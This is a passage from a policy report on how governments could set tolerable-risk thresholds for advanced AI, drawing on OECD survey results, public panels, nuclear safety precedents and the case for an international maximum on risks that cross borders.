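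Existing laws contain parts of the middle position. California has fixed a size of harm. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code of Practice as requiring signatories to set their own thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them. A law that combined the two and added a likelihood would fully implement the middle position. Of the options governments have now, this would change companies' current practices the least, because they could keep their capability thresholds and would only have to show where the thresholds came from.

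### Panels and the public

The experts in the OECD survey preferred mixed panels to governments or companies alone. They also rated whose views the people setting thresholds should hear:

| Source of advice | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
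| The public | 0.66 |

Respondents placed the people who would bear the risk below the companies that create it. Some explained that the public, including the people most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Some might also have answered differently if the list had separated advice about facts from advice about values.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, gives some support to both sides. Participants described a wide range of risks across different uses of AI, although earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a few. Their knowledge also had gaps. People can use AI tools competently without knowing about potentially harmful ways in which companies develop them.

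These findings suggest asking the public about the part of the judgement that does not depend on technical knowledge. Citizens cannot estimate the chance that a chatbot will help a terrorist, and neither can most ministers, but citizens can say whether faster drug research is worth a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths, once somebody has explained both. The surveyed experts were neutral (−0.02) about inferring the answer instead from the risks that people take every day, such as driving. People choose to drive, but they may not have chosen the risks from AI.

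It is hard to reach the general public through a consultation. Alongside its expert survey, the OECD held a consultation in the summer of 2024 that anyone could join. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom were also among the surveyed experts. The participants who discussed how to set thresholds mentioned expert assessment more often than public consultation. A consultation that people have to find on a policy website and log in to answer will mostly attract people who already work on the subject. A randomly chosen panel, paid for its time and given independent briefings, would probably be a better way to reach the public.

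Some researchers doubt that companies or officials would act on what such a panel said. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused, and that critics accuse some efforts to build many people's values into AI of "pluralism washing". Ziosi and colleagues say developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public should work out acceptance criteria tied to harm, but they leave out regulators. A panel without a regulator behind it can only advise, but a government would at least be embarrassed to ignore it if it had to publish the panel's figure next to its own and explain any difference.

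### Countries that tolerate different risks

A limit that suits one country may not suit another. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country might recover from damage to its infrastructure that would be catastrophic for a poor one, and that a system which works worse for one group may cause deeper resentment where that group has a history of mistreatment. They treat these differences as a reason not to leave tolerances to industry, but the differences also make tolerances difficult for governments to set.

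Nuclear regulators accept differences between national thresholds. According to Behrens and Özcan, the United States requires operators to keep the chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, and France sets a limit ten times stricter. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes common safety standards and leaves the detailed thresholds to national authorities. This mostly works because reactors don't move, and the country that licenses a reactor bears most of the risk.

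If each government set its own threshold, every country would be exposed to the risk that the most lenient one accepted. Suppose one country tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that a model helps somebody start an epidemic, and its neighbour tolerates 1 in 100,000. If a company releases a model that meets only the lenient limit, the neighbour can block it at home, but an attacker may use it in the lenient country, and the virus would then spread across the border.

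Governments would therefore need a common maximum for epidemics and other harms that spread, though each country could set stricter limits for its own companies. The surveyed experts agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that governments with very different views on regulation share an instinct that somebody should test for the same four dangers before a model is released, citing work in China, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. Negotiators could start with those four dangers, but they would still have to agree on a threshold for each.

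Countries don't need to agree on a maximum level of risk for harms that stay mostly within one country. If a model that scores loan applications treats one group unfairly, the country where the lender operates can ban that use without waiting for other countries.
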